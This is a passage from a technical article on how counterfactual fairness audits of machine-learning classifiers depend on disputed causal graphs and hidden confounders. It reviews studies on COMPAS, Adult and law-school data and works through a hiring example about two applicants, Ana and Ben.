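| Indirect | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both effects change sign, but this is weak evidence that the graph matters. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of both estimates were above 39 percentage points, about four times the differences in the table. The researchers say the direct estimates can't be distinguished from zero. The expert's graph also contains loops, which make it unclear what a direct or indirect effect in it would mean.

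The change in the variables' roles is easier to interpret. Under the expert's graph, measurements such as blood pressure and serum sodium are mediators, so any effect gender has on them is part of its effect on death. Under the FCI graph, every variable except ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) is a confounder, and the confounders' contributions count as spurious correlation. The contribution of ejection fraction fell only from 3.59% to 2.41%. Someone trying to reduce a gap between men and women could consider many variables under the expert's graph, but only ejection fraction under the FCI graph.

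The group's other study, of Alzheimer's disease, has a clearer result because the effect is large compared with the noise. Nagesh and colleagues used the same 100 rows of simulated data to estimate the effect of sex on a cognitive test score under different graphs. The true graph gave an estimate of −0.57, with a 95% interval from −0.70 to −0.44. Graphs that a language model drew by considering one pair of variables at a time gave estimates from −0.60 to +0.52. The graph from GES gave −0.84, which has the right sign only because errors cancelled. That graph had nine routes from sex to the score, and the effect along the one real route had the wrong sign.

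### Do recommended fairness practices survive?

Software engineers also rely on rules of thumb, such as leaving out the protected attribute or choosing features a certain way. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such practices keep working when the causal graph changes, using three kinds of model and six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and the law school data.

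The tool varies the data as well as the causal graph. It runs a discovery algorithm, lists the graphs consistent with the algorithm's partially directed output, and fits equations to each graph, with 1,000 versions of the arrow strengths. It then generates artificial datasets from these models and discards rows that are too far from the real data. For each dataset, it trains a model with and without the practice and records the change in the equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often people with a good outcome get a good prediction. It then searches for two neighbouring datasets on which the practice has conflicting effects. Finding a pair usually takes about five minutes.

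The paper refers to eight practices without listing them, but its experiments cover the eight below. Except where noted, the figures give the range of changes in the gap, in points, for logistic regression on Adult. A positive number means the practice widened the gap.

| Practice | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Drop a few ordinary features at random | Up to +15 in one graph, only reductions in another |
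| Keep a fixed number of top features | +23 and −8 |
| Keep the top tenth of features | +29 and −44 |
| Keep features that pass a significance test | +10 and −1 |
| Drop the protected attribute | −1 and −47 |
| Tune the model's settings | No setting affected fairness consistently |
| Set a different threshold for each group | +27 and −10; robust in 5 of 15 cases |
| Calibrated equalised odds | +7 and −12; robust in 2 of 15 cases |

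Calibrated equalised odds adjusts a model's scores to even out errors between groups while keeping the scores meaningful as probabilities. The 15 cases for the last two practices pair each of five datasets with each of three kinds of model.

Monjezi and colleagues conclude that the significance test was the most robust way to choose features. It changed the gap by at most 3 points in either direction on the law school and student data, for all three kinds of model, though on the heart disease data with logistic regression the changes were +10 and −14 points. But a practice can be robust because it barely changes the gap, which makes it of little use to an engineer who wants to shrink the gap. On the original Adult data, the significance test didn't change the gap at all. The five cases in which group-specific thresholds were robust are the ones where they moved the gap by 3 points or less.

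The first row is the most direct test of a disputed arrow. Dropping features often made the gap larger when gender affected occupation, but made it smaller every time when the tool reversed this arrow. Equivalent graphs can generate exactly the same distribution, so reversing the arrow doesn't by itself change the data. The difference has to come from the equations the researchers chose, the arrow strengths or chance. In all 18 combinations of dataset and model, the two most extreme datasets for the significance test came from graphs with identical arrows.

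The search also looks for extreme cases, so it shows that a practice can fail but not how often. Some of the figures are doubtful. The paper's text gives changes of −13 and +9 points for dropping gender on Adult, but its table gives −1 and −47. Its introduction also calls the settings of logistic regression robust, although its results section finds no evidence for this.

### From estimated effects to predictors

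The total effect is the steadiest of these measures. In Binkytė and colleagues' results, it varied by a factor of 2.5 on COMPAS and 1.25 on Adult and never changed sign. Estimates of how much of the effect is direct, or goes through illegitimate variables, depend much more on the graph. An auditor needs those estimates to decide whether a gap is unfair.

These ranges don't measure how much decisions would change. The COMPAS figures above describe whether defendants reoffended, not the risk scores that courts used. The researchers also didn't build a fair predictor under each graph and compare the results.

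In Ana and Ben's example, the total effect of A on the outcome is 0.5 under Graph 2 and 1.5 under Graph 3, yet both graphs give the same predictor. Graphs 1 and 3 have the same total effect but give different predictors. So a large change in an estimated effect may not change any decision, and two graphs may lead to different hiring decisions even when they agree on the effect.

The effect on decisions also depends on the predictor's inputs and cutoff. If a lender's model doesn't use marital status or anything that depends on it, changing the assumption about whether sex affects marital status may change the estimated discrimination in the data without changing any loan decisions. But if many applicants are close to the cutoff, a small change in the predictions can reverse many decisions.

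In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied three kinds of classifier on 14 datasets. They used causal graphs to describe flaws in the data, such as biased performance reviews or missing repayment records for rejected borrowers, and calculated how far these could distort common fairness metrics. Even small flaws could make a metric uninformative. Demographic parity was the least affected, since it compares predictions without using the recorded outcomes. Predictive parity, which compares how reliable positive predictions are in each group, was the most affected. However, the graphs represent measurement and selection problems, not disputes about whether sex affects education.

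Valério and colleagues come closer by testing one trained classifier under many graphs and counting how often its decision changes when the protected attribute does. An institution choosing between graphs would also need to train a fair predictor under each graph and count how many applicants get different decisions from different predictors.

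## How can sensitivity to the graph be measured?

An institution can measure how much the dispute matters even when nobody can settle which graph is right. The method depends on whether people have a short list of rival graphs, agree on a few restrictions that leave hundreds of graphs open, or suspect unrecorded common causes.

### A short list of graphs

If there are only a few candidate graphs, the institution can build a fair predictor under each one and then score every predictor under every graph. To do this, it needs a dataset, each graph's equations, and the cutoff it will use for decisions.

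1. Fit each graph's equations to the data.
2. Build a fair predictor under each graph.
3. Take one predictor and one graph. Switch each person's protected attribute, recompute everything that descends from it in that graph, and run the predictor again. The average size of the change is the fairness violation.
4. Count the people whose decision changes when their attribute does.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every pairing of predictor and graph.

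For Ana and Ben's employer, with the cutoff at 1.0, the results are as follows.

| Predictor | Violation, Graph 1 | Violation, Graph 2 or 3 | Changed decisions, Graph 1 | Changed decisions, Graph 2 or 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness: E + 0.5A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 53% | 17% |
| Fair under Graph 1: 0.75 + (E − A) | 0 | 1 | 0% | 33% |
| Fair under Graphs 2 and 3: E + 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 37% | 0% |
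| 0.75 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Graphs 2 and 3 share a column because the calculation holds the test score fixed in both cases.

Each of the two fair predictors that use the score has a violation of 0 under its own graph and 1 under the other, so neither is a neutral default. Their errors also hurt different groups. If Graph 1 is right, E + 0.25 gives Ana 0.85, but she would have got 1.85 in group 1 and been hired. If Graph 2 is right, 0.75 + (E − A) gives Ben 0.95, but he would have got 1.95 in group 0. Absolute values don't show which group each error hurts, so an auditor should report that too.

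Under Graph 2, the predictor built for Graph 1 has twice the violation of the predictor with no fairness correction. E + 0.25 is never worse than no correction, but under Graph 1 it leaves two-thirds of A's influence.

The share of changed decisions depends on the cutoff and on which people are counted. If the employer hired only people scoring above 3.0, E + 0.25 would still have a violation of 1 under Graph 1, and only about 4% of all applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group. But among the people hired from group 1, 93% would have been rejected if they belonged to group 0.

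The institution can also measure the share of people who get different decisions from the two fair predictors, which is 19% here. Once the predictors exist, it can calculate this share without counterfactuals. The share shows how much the choice of predictor matters to applicants, but not which predictor is fairer.

The main weakness of this method is that the true graph may not be on the list. The scores also depend on the equations, since under the same graph Bob's income as an immigrant was 0.70 with one set of equations and 0.64 with another. And the table doesn't determine which predictor to use, because somebody has to estimate how likely each graph is or decide to go by the worst case. If the employer is 70% confident in Graph 1, the expected violation is 0.3 for the Graph 1 predictor and 0.7 for E + 0.25, but the worst case is 1 for both.

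Leaving an arrow out can make a discriminatory system look fair. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated loan applicants with a built-in penalty for women and trained a classifier that approved 45% of men and 16% of women. They then counted how many decisions changed when they switched gender along the forbidden paths only.

| Graph used for the audit | Changed decisions |
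| --- | --- |
| Correct graph | 43.0% |
| Direct arrow from gender to approval left out | 1.2% |
| One false arrow added | 44.5% |

They treat anything above 5% as a failure, so the same classifier fails the audit under the correct graph and passes it when the arrow is missing. The 1.2% figure and its confidence interval are identical to those they report for a dataset with no built-in penalty, so the figure may not be a separate measurement. They also conclude that a false arrow does little harm, but they tried only one and don't say which. In Ana and Ben's case, adding an arrow from A to the score raises the violation of E + 0.25 from 0 to 1.

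### Hundreds of graphs

With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, too many to list by hand. Valério and colleagues instead ask the modeller for restrictions, such as "nothing affects race", and use an algorithm to find the graphs. Their method takes a dataset, a trained classifier and the restrictions as inputs.

1. Draw a new sample from the training data, with replacement, and repeat this up to 100 times.
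2. Run a causal discovery algorithm (BOSS) on each sample under the restrictions. Each run gives a partially directed graph.
3. List every graph that each partially directed graph stands for, and put them all in one collection.
4. Measure how much the graphs in the collection disagree.
5. Fit linear equations to each graph, and use them to compute what each person in the test data would look like with a different protected attribute.
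6. Run the classifier on these counterfactual people, and record the switch rate for each graph. This is the share of people with a negative decision who would get a positive one, or the reverse.
7. Report the average switch rate and the interval that contains 95% of the graphs' rates.

The measure of disagreement in step 4 is entropy. If a share p of the graphs contain a given arrow, the entropy of that arrow is

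H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An arrow's entropy is 0 if all the graphs agree about it, 1 if they split evenly, and 0.47 if the arrow appears in 90% of them. Valério and colleagues average the entropy over all the arrows that appear in at least one graph. They then do the same for only the protected attribute and its descendants, since the rest of the graph can't affect the audit.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases with a binary attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers used the features but not A. The table gives results for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The switch rate here is the share of people with a negative decision who would get a positive one if A changed from 0 to 1.

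| Restriction | Entropy around A | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.61 | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.37 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.26 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.90 | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |

A modeller who puts A first would conclude that the classifier discriminates, and one who forbids the arrow from A to X₁ would conclude that it doesn't. Both intervals are fairly narrow, and they don't overlap. So an interval measures only the uncertainty that remains once you accept the restrictions.

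The drop from 0.595 to 0.003 seems to occur because the algorithm replaced A → X₁ with X₁ → A. The paper's description of the run that forbids A → X₁ is garbled, but its graph counts and entropies match exactly if that run had no time order, which would have allowed the reversal. On this reading, X₁ affects A in all 209 graphs, and A affects anything in only nine. If A were race and X₁ a test score, the finding of no discrimination would depend on test scores affecting people's race. People who deny that race affects scores usually think a hidden factor explains the correlation, as in Graph 2. The method can't represent their view because it assumes there are no hidden variables.

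The averages can also be misleading. With no restrictions, the counts imply that A affects X₁ in about a third of the graphs. The switch rate is about 0.6 in those graphs and close to zero in the rest, so the average of 0.210 is not typical of either group. The average also gives more weight to samples with less informative results, because a partially directed graph that represents six graphs adds twice as many to the collection as one that represents three. A histogram of the switch rates would avoid the first problem. Another option is to look for extremes, as Monjezi and colleagues do.

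### Results for COMPAS and Adult

Valério and colleagues then trained three classifiers to predict reoffending in the COMPAS data, without race as an input. They kept only Black and white defendants. Their restrictions put race, age and sex first, with no arrows among them, and the charge and criminal record second. This left 352 graphs, down from 1,061. The table shows the average switch rates under these restrictions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

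| Classifier | White defendants predicted not to reoffend whose prediction would switch if they were Black | Black defendants predicted to reoffend whose prediction would switch if they were white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8–28.8) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7) |

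The choice of classifier matters much more here than the choice among the 352 graphs. But the intervals are suspiciously narrow, and two have zero width. They leave out the assumptions people are most likely to dispute, because every graph has linear equations and no hidden causes, and none accounts for the data covering only people the police had arrested.

An audit using the Adult census data tested whether classifiers that predict high incomes treat women unfairly. With no restrictions on the graph, it pointed to no discrimination, but with a lot of uncertainty. When sex, race, age and native country were required to come first in the causal order, it pointed to discrimination against women with little uncertainty. The audit used only ten resamples. The paper lists 29 different partially directed graphs for the restricted run, which must be a misprint because ten resamples can't produce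 that many.

Changes in entropy are hard to interpret. When Valério and colleagues added the restrictions to the Adult data, total entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67, and the entropy around sex rose from 0.65 to 0.76. In the COMPAS data, total entropy fell but the entropy around race rose. They suggest that a rise in entropy means the data don't support the restrictions. That can't be right in general, because almost everyone accepts the restriction that income-related variables don't affect a person's age. They also give a better explanation, that the restrictions ruled out arrows that made no sense but to which the algorithm had assigned high confidence.

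### Hidden common causes

Ana and Ben's dispute about a hidden cause is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose A accounts for c points of the one-point gap in test scores, and a hidden common cause accounts for the rest. The Graph 1 predictor then has a violation of 1 − c, and E + 0.25 has a violation of c. If the employer tolerates a violation of up to 0.2, the Graph 1 predictor is acceptable when c is at least 0.8, and E + 0.25 is acceptable when c is at most 0.2. Neither is acceptable when c is between 0.2 and 0.8.

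With more variables this takes a computer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, start with a graph that has no hidden causes, which they call Model A. For the law school it is

GPA = f(race) + ε₁ and LSAT = g(race, GPA) + ε₂,

where the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent. Model B has the same equations, but the noise terms have a correlation p, as they would if something unrecorded affected both scores. The data can't determine p, so the modeller sets a limit on it and looks for the worst case within that limit.

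1. Fit Model A, compute each student's residuals, and train a fair predictor on them.
2. Fix a value of p and fit Model B.
3. Use Model B to compute each student's GPA and LSAT score if their race had been different.
4. Put those scores through Model A's equations to get the residuals that the predictor would see.
5. Compare the two predictions for each student.

The violation is the average squared difference,

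(1/n) Σ [Ŷ(student) − Ŷ(counterfactual student)]².

If Model A is right, the two predictions are the same and the violation is zero.

In the law school data, the violation jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, stayed fairly flat from about 0.1 to 0.9, and then rose again. It was smaller for negative correlations. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a slight misfit in the model and the later rise from numerical instability.

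A hidden cause of GPA and LSAT shouldn't matter much. Suppose that the equations are linear and race is independent of both noise terms. The hidden cause then changes how much of the racial gap in LSAT scores runs through GPA, but not the total gap in either score, which the data determine. A student's counterfactual scores are therefore the same for every p, and the violation is zero apart from estimation error. The same is true of curved equations if Model A's regressions are flexible enough, so the measured violations probably come mostly from the fitting. The hidden causes that do matter are those shared by race and a score, as in Graph 2. The search doesn't include them because it only lets the noise terms of the other features correlate.

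Their second test used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service. They predicted employees' overall health from satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. In their graph, race affects all three kinds of satisfaction, satisfaction with the organisation affects the other two, and satisfaction with the manager affects satisfaction with the job. All three noise terms can correlate with one another, which gives three correlations to choose. These constrain one another, so each can't always be set to its limit. For example, if one noise term correlates equally with two others that are uncorrelated, that correlation can't exceed about 0.71. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore used gradient-based optimisation to search for the worst combination. The resulting curve had the same shape, with an early jump, a plateau and a small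 rise at the end.

They also report that the fair predictor scored lower than two ordinary predictors at every level of correlation in both datasets. This comparison is misleading because they scored the ordinary predictors differently. They measured how much the fair predictor's predictions change when race changes, but for the ordinary predictors they measured how far the predictions are from the fair predictor's, without changing anyone's race.

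If Graph 1 is right in Ana and Ben's example, the distance measure ranks an unfair predictor ahead of a fair one. Giving everyone 0.75 is perfectly fair, but its average squared distance from the Graph 1 predictor is 1. The predictor E + 0.25 is unfair, with a squared violation of 1, but its distance is only 0.25.

### Bounds on each kind of effect

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, allow the protected attribute to share hidden causes with the outcome, a mediator or a recorded confounder, so their method covers disputes like Graph 2. They bound three quantities: the direct effect, the indirect effect through mediators, and the "spurious" effect, which is correlation due to confounders.

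A number Γ limits the strength of the hidden causes. When there are two groups, the limit is

1/Γ ≤ odds of being in group 1, given z and u ÷ odds of being in group 1, given z ≤ Γ,

where z stands for the recorded confounders and u for the hidden one. If Γ = 1, the hidden variable carries no extra information about group membership. If Γ = 2, it can at most double or halve the odds, so someone with a 50% chance of being in group 1 could turn out to have a chance anywhere from 33% to 67%. Schröder and colleagues derive formulas for the largest and smallest effect that any model within this limit could produce. They also train predictors that keep even the worst case close to zero.

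In a simulation with a hidden cause of the attribute and the outcome, they got the following bounds.

| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there are no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The ordinary fairness constraint already removed most of the indirect effect. The worst-case version also reduced the direct effect by about 0.05, but this reduction is no larger than the standard deviation of the middle row's direct effect across five runs.

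They also predicted prison sentences for drug offenders, using a US survey of inmates. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in this dataset, so these results can't show that the bounds are right. A simple rule that equalised average sentences would have produced much the same results.

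### Wrong labels and missing people

People can also dispute how the data came to be recorded. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes and colleagues consider three flaws: labels that differ from what the institution wants to predict, people missing from the data, and policies that affect the outcome, such as a bank's interest rates, which affect who repays. All the standard fairness datasets that involve a real decision had at least one of these flaws, and about 60% had all three.

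The method needs only the protected attribute, the outcome and the prediction. The auditor draws the flaw as a causal graph and limits how large the flaw can be, such as "at most 5% of labels are wrong". A program then finds the highest and lowest values of the fairness metric that are consistent with both the data and that limit.

A classifier was trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalised odds, meaning equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels are wrong and up to 5% of the population is missing, the true gap in error rates could be as large as the metric allows. This is a worst case, and it may require all the errors to fall on the same few people. But unless the auditor can rule such cases out, the audit provides almost no information about the true gap.

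People missing from the data affect counterfactual measures less. Suppose changing the protected attribute alters the prediction for 20% of the people in the data, and 10% of the population is missing. The figure for the whole population is then between 18% and 28%.

Deleting a single arrow can also make these bounds far narrower. In the COMPAS data, the label records whether the authorities caught someone reoffending, so it misses people who reoffended without being caught. Suppose it never wrongly marks someone as a reoffender. If a defendant's features affect whether they get caught, the data are consistent with a range of false negative rates (the share of reoffenders the classifier misses). If the auditor deletes the arrow from features to recording, the range shrinks to one number, because the reoffenders who weren't caught are then assumed to have the same mix of features as those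 who were. But features probably do affect who gets caught, so that number could easily be wrong. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting the analysis with few assumptions and then adding more, so that everyone can see which assumption produces the result.

### Uncertain graphs with hidden causes

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, account for both uncertain graphs and hidden causes. They run FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, and discard the graphs that contradict background knowledge. For each remaining graph, they sample many structural causal models that fit the data, compute the fairness measure in each, and pool the results into one interval. Like averaging, pooling can obscure a graph that implies serious discrimination when many others don't.

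They applied this to the COMPAS risk score itself. Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The table shows how they divide the race and sex gaps, with 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 |
| Sex | 0 | −2 to 17 | −13 to 15 |

By this analysis, the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race, but the zeros follow from the graph. Rho and colleagues allowed a hidden common cause wherever FCI's output was compatible with one, and ended up with a single graph in which no chain of arrows leads from race to the score. The whole racial gap must therefore be spurious under that graph. They argue that people should still regard the gap as unfair, since nobody knows which hidden variables produce it.

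Valério and colleagues found that between 27% and 42% of white defendants whom their classifiers predicted not to reoffend would get the opposite prediction if they were Black. They studied their own classifiers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast looks a lot like Ana and Ben's. If you rule out hidden causes, the link between race and criminal record is treated as an effect of race and the classifiers are unfair, but if you allow hidden causes and prefer them wherever possible, race has no effect and the score is fair. Neither group's intervals include the other's position.

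### How sensitive is too sensitive?

To use any of these methods, someone must choose a limit on the assumptions, such as the largest plausible Γ or the list of restrictions, and a limit on the result, such as the largest violation the institution will tolerate.

An auditor can put off choosing the strength of hidden confounding. *Sensitivity analysis* originally dealt with questions like whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the correlation, and experts then judged whether a cause that strong was plausible. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) distinguishes this approach from methods that fix the strength in advance and report bounds. With Schröder and colleagues' method, an auditor can either fix Γ in advance or raise it until the interval includes zero and report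 that value of Γ.

The experts still need something to compare the value with. Schröder and colleagues suggest using recorded variables, for example by assuming that the hidden cause is no stronger than the strongest of them. This is reasonable when the data include the main influences on the outcome, but less convincing for a job application, because childhood circumstances are probably more closely related to a person's race and test scores than anything on the form is.

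For the second limit, Kilbertus and colleagues suggest using the violation of a predictor that ignores the causal graph. This limit is very lenient, because a predictor could meet it while removing hardly any of the influence of race. Kareem and Çeliktaş use 5% of decisions and give no reason for it. The exact limit hardly mattered in their test, because at least 21% of decisions changed even with the strongest hidden cause they tried, though they also chose that maximum strength.

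A limit stated in terms of decisions is easier to justify to the people affected. If c could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the order is unsettled for about 26% of pairs made up of one applicant from Ana's group and one from Ben's. If the parties can agree that c is between 0.5 and 0.7, that falls to about 5%. Ana and Ben are among the 5%, because they tie when c is 0.6, but the employer knows that the dispute affects few other pairs and could have a person review the unsettled ones.

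Whoever sets the limits can often determine the verdict, especially after seeing the results. An auditor can produce a pass by stopping just before Γ makes the interval too wide, or a failure by raising Γ further. Zanna and colleagues argue that "undetermined" should be an acceptable finding, and that an institution's claims and actions should be no stronger than its evidence. By that standard, Ana and Ben's employer should not advertise either predictor as fair without naming the graph it depends on.

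## Can one predictor be fair under several graphs at once?

If one predictor were fair under every candidate graph, Ana and Ben's employer could use it without settling the dispute. Predicting 0.75 for everyone is fair under all three graphs, but it ignores the test score. No useful predictor in their case is exactly fair under all three, although some come closer than others.

### Why exact fairness fails

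Write f(e, a) for the prediction for someone in group a with score e. Under Graph 1, a person from group 0 who scored e would have scored e + 1 in group 1, so fairness requires

f(e, 0) = f(e + 1, 1).

Under Graphs 2 and 3 the calculation holds the score fixed, so fairness requires

f(e, 0) = f(e, 1).

The second condition means that the prediction can't depend on group. The first condition then becomes f(e) = f(e + 1) for every score e, so Ana, on 0.6, must get the same prediction as people on 1.6, 2.6 and so on. If the predictor never falls as the score rises, it must be constant. A predictor that isn't constant must repeat itself every point, for example by using only the digits after the decimal point, which are practically useless for predicting job performance.

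Narrowing the dispute doesn't help. Suppose the parties agree that A accounts for between 0.5 and 0.7 of the one-point gap. Someone in group 0 who scored 0.6 must then get the same prediction as everyone in group 1 who scored between 1.1 and 1.3, and someone who scored 0.7 must match everyone between 1.2 and 1.4. These ranges overlap, so both people must get the same prediction. The ranges for any two nearby scores overlap in the same way, which links all the scores together, so everybody gets the same prediction.

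Russell and colleagues point out that each extra causal model adds constraints, until only constant predictors satisfy them all. Uncertain counterfactuals tighten the constraints further. In Silva's variant of Graph 1, where a person's noise terms in the two groups have a correlation of 0.5, Ana's score in group 1 would average 1.3 but could take any value, so an exactly fair predictor would have to give her the same prediction as everyone in group 1, whatever their scores.

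Even a modeller who uses only one graph can be left with a constant predictor. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, call a predictor fully fair if its direct and indirect effects are both zero. Counterfactual fairness, by contrast, lets the two effects cancel out, as they do in E − A. In Ana and Ben's case, a linear predictor with neither effect has to be constant. Plečko and Bareinboim's method also splits the loss of accuracy by path, and here almost all of the loss comes from removing the indirect effect.

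### Settling for approximate fairness

Russell and colleagues therefore allow predictions to change a little. Write x(a′) for what a person's features would be if their attribute were a′. If the model determines those features exactly, the rule is

|f(x(a), a) − f(x(a′), a′)| ≤ ε

for every person and every alternative a′. If the model gives only probabilities, the rule is

P(|f(x(a), a) − f(x(a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

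With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, there must be at least a 95% chance that the person's prediction would change by no more than 0.1.

To train a predictor under m causal models, they minimise

average prediction error + λ × (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ),

where Pⱼ is the average penalty under model j and λ sets how much the penalties count. For each person and each alternative attribute, the penalty is

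max{0, |change in prediction| − ε}.

The paper's penalty grows with the size of the violation. A penalty of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise would be simpler, but a small adjustment to the predictor would usually leave it unchanged, so the training algorithm couldn't use it to find which adjustments help. The paper's penalty is also convex for predictors that are linear in their weights, so if the prediction error is convex too, training can find the best solution.

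1. Fit each causal model to the data.
2. Use each model to generate counterfactual versions of everyone in the training data.
3. Choose a value of λ and train the predictor on random batches of people and their counterfactuals.
4. Repeat for other values of λ, and keep the smallest one for which the fairness rule holds under every model.

The counterfactuals are needed only during training. A law school could apply the finished predictor to an applicant's recorded data without estimating the applicant's hidden "knowledge".

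Step 3 adds the penalties together, so it doesn't specifically target the graph with the largest violation. The worst case matters only in step 4.

### A compromise for Ana and Ben

One family of compromises subtracts half of A from the score and then multiplies by a number b between 0 and 1:

Ŷ = b(E − A/2) + 0.75 − 0.25b.

Under Graph 1, moving someone from group 0 to group 1 raises E by 1 and A/2 by a half, so the prediction rises by b/2. Under Graphs 2 and 3 only A changes, so the prediction falls by b/2. The violation is therefore b/2 under all three graphs. The added squared error is

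0.25(1.5 − b/2)² + (1 − b)²,

and no linear predictor with a worst-case violation of b/2 has a smaller one. The table also shows the share of applicants whose decision would change with their group if the cutoff is 1.0.

| b | Violation | Added squared error | Changed decisions, Graph 1 | Changed decisions, Graph 2 or 3 | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 19% | 17% | 1.10 | 1.20 |
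| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 17% | 16% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5625 | 0% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With b = 1, the employer hires both Ana and Ben. The worst-case violation is half that of either single-graph predictor, and the added error is less than half that of the Graph 1 predictor. But if Graph 2 is right, the compromise is no fairer than the uncorrected predictor, E + 0.5A. Both have a violation of 0.5 and change 17% of decisions, although the compromise favours group 0 rather than group 1.

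The compromise with b = 1 is also exactly fair if A accounts for half the gap in scores. So the worst-case approach gives the same predictor as believing the truth is halfway between Graphs 1 and 2, even though it seems to require no position on the graph.

Lowering b reduces the violation without changing anyone's rank, so an employer with a fixed number of jobs would hire the same people for every b above zero. Even with a fixed cutoff, halving the violation lowers the share of decisions that change under Graph 1 only from 19% to 17%. Anyone who uses Russell and colleagues' method to make decisions should therefore check how many decisions change as well as whether predictions stay within ε.

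### The law school and COMPAS experiments

Russell and colleagues tested their method on the law school data, using only Black and white students and treating race as the protected attribute. Their two causal models were the residual and "knowledge" models from the original counterfactual fairness paper. They trained linear predictors on 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged five runs. For each ε and δ, they chose the smallest λ for which the fairness rule held for 95% of people under both models. As expected, lowering ε made the predictor less accurate.

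In the COMPAS experiment, the task was to predict whether Black and white defendants would reoffend. Both causal models included hidden variables for juvenile and adult criminality and differed only in some of their arrows. With small values of δ, logistic regression and a three-layer neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant prediction, and they approached the accuracy of the unconstrained classifiers as ε rose. The neural network generally handled the trade-off between accuracy and fairness better at larger values of δ, but logistic regression matched it when δ was 0.5 and ε was at least 0.13.

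That last setting gives a weak guarantee. A person's prediction could change by more than 0.13 in up to half of their possible counterfactuals, and for 5% of people it could change by that much in more than half.

The disagreements were also mild. Race affects both scores in both law school models, and it affects the charge, criminal record and COMPAS score in both COMPAS models. Neither experiment included a model without these arrows, so neither tested the sort of disagreement Ana and Ben have. The results therefore show that the method can reconcile models with broadly similar assumptions about what race affects, but not how much accuracy would be lost in reconciling people who disagree about that.

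The three reviewers of Russell and colleagues for the 2017 NIPS conference raised several other objections:

- One reviewer wanted tests with many more causal models, and doubted that a simple model of the hidden variables could capture all their effects.
- Another pointed out that the method needs a list of complete models, with equations and noise distributions. Russell and colleagues had suggested getting candidates from experts or from algorithms such as PC and FCI. The reviewer replied that even when these algorithms find a single graph, they don't supply the rest of the model.
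- The third asked how to weight the models, and noted that there was no baseline method for comparison.

The second objection is the most serious in practice, because errors in the equations carry over into the counterfactuals. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise to counterfactuals in simulations, the predictors they tested tended to become less fair as the noise increased.

A simple baseline is to shrink an ordinary predictor towards the average, which also reduces every violation. In Ana and Ben's case, shrinking E + 0.5A to a third of its spread reduces its worst-case violation to 0.5 but adds 0.69 to the squared error. The compromise with b = 1 has the same worst-case violation but adds only 0.25, so comparing the graphs helps here. Silva, who co-wrote the paper, later called it an "early but primitive example" of working with counterfactuals that data only partly determine.

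### Averaging or the worst case?

An employer who can put a probability on each graph could average the fair predictors instead. Russell and colleagues object that the averaged prediction may be badly unfair to someone under one or even all of the graphs, and that regulators may require evidence that the worst-case violation is small.

Suppose the employer gives Graph 1 a probability of p and Graph 2 the rest. The average of their fair predictors is

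Ŷ = E − pA + 0.25 + 0.5p,

with a violation of 1 − p under Graph 1 and p under Graph 2. The first objection is therefore correct, since the average is fair under neither graph unless the employer is certain. But when p is 0.5, the average is exactly the compromise with b = 1. Averaging does badly in the worst case only when the probabilities are lopsided.

Averaging can also be worse than choosing the more likely graph. If p is 0.7, the average has an expected violation of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 for the Graph 1 predictor. But the average has a lower expected squared violation, 0.21 compared with 0.3. So averaging makes sense for someone who would accept a near-certain moderate violation to avoid a possible large one.

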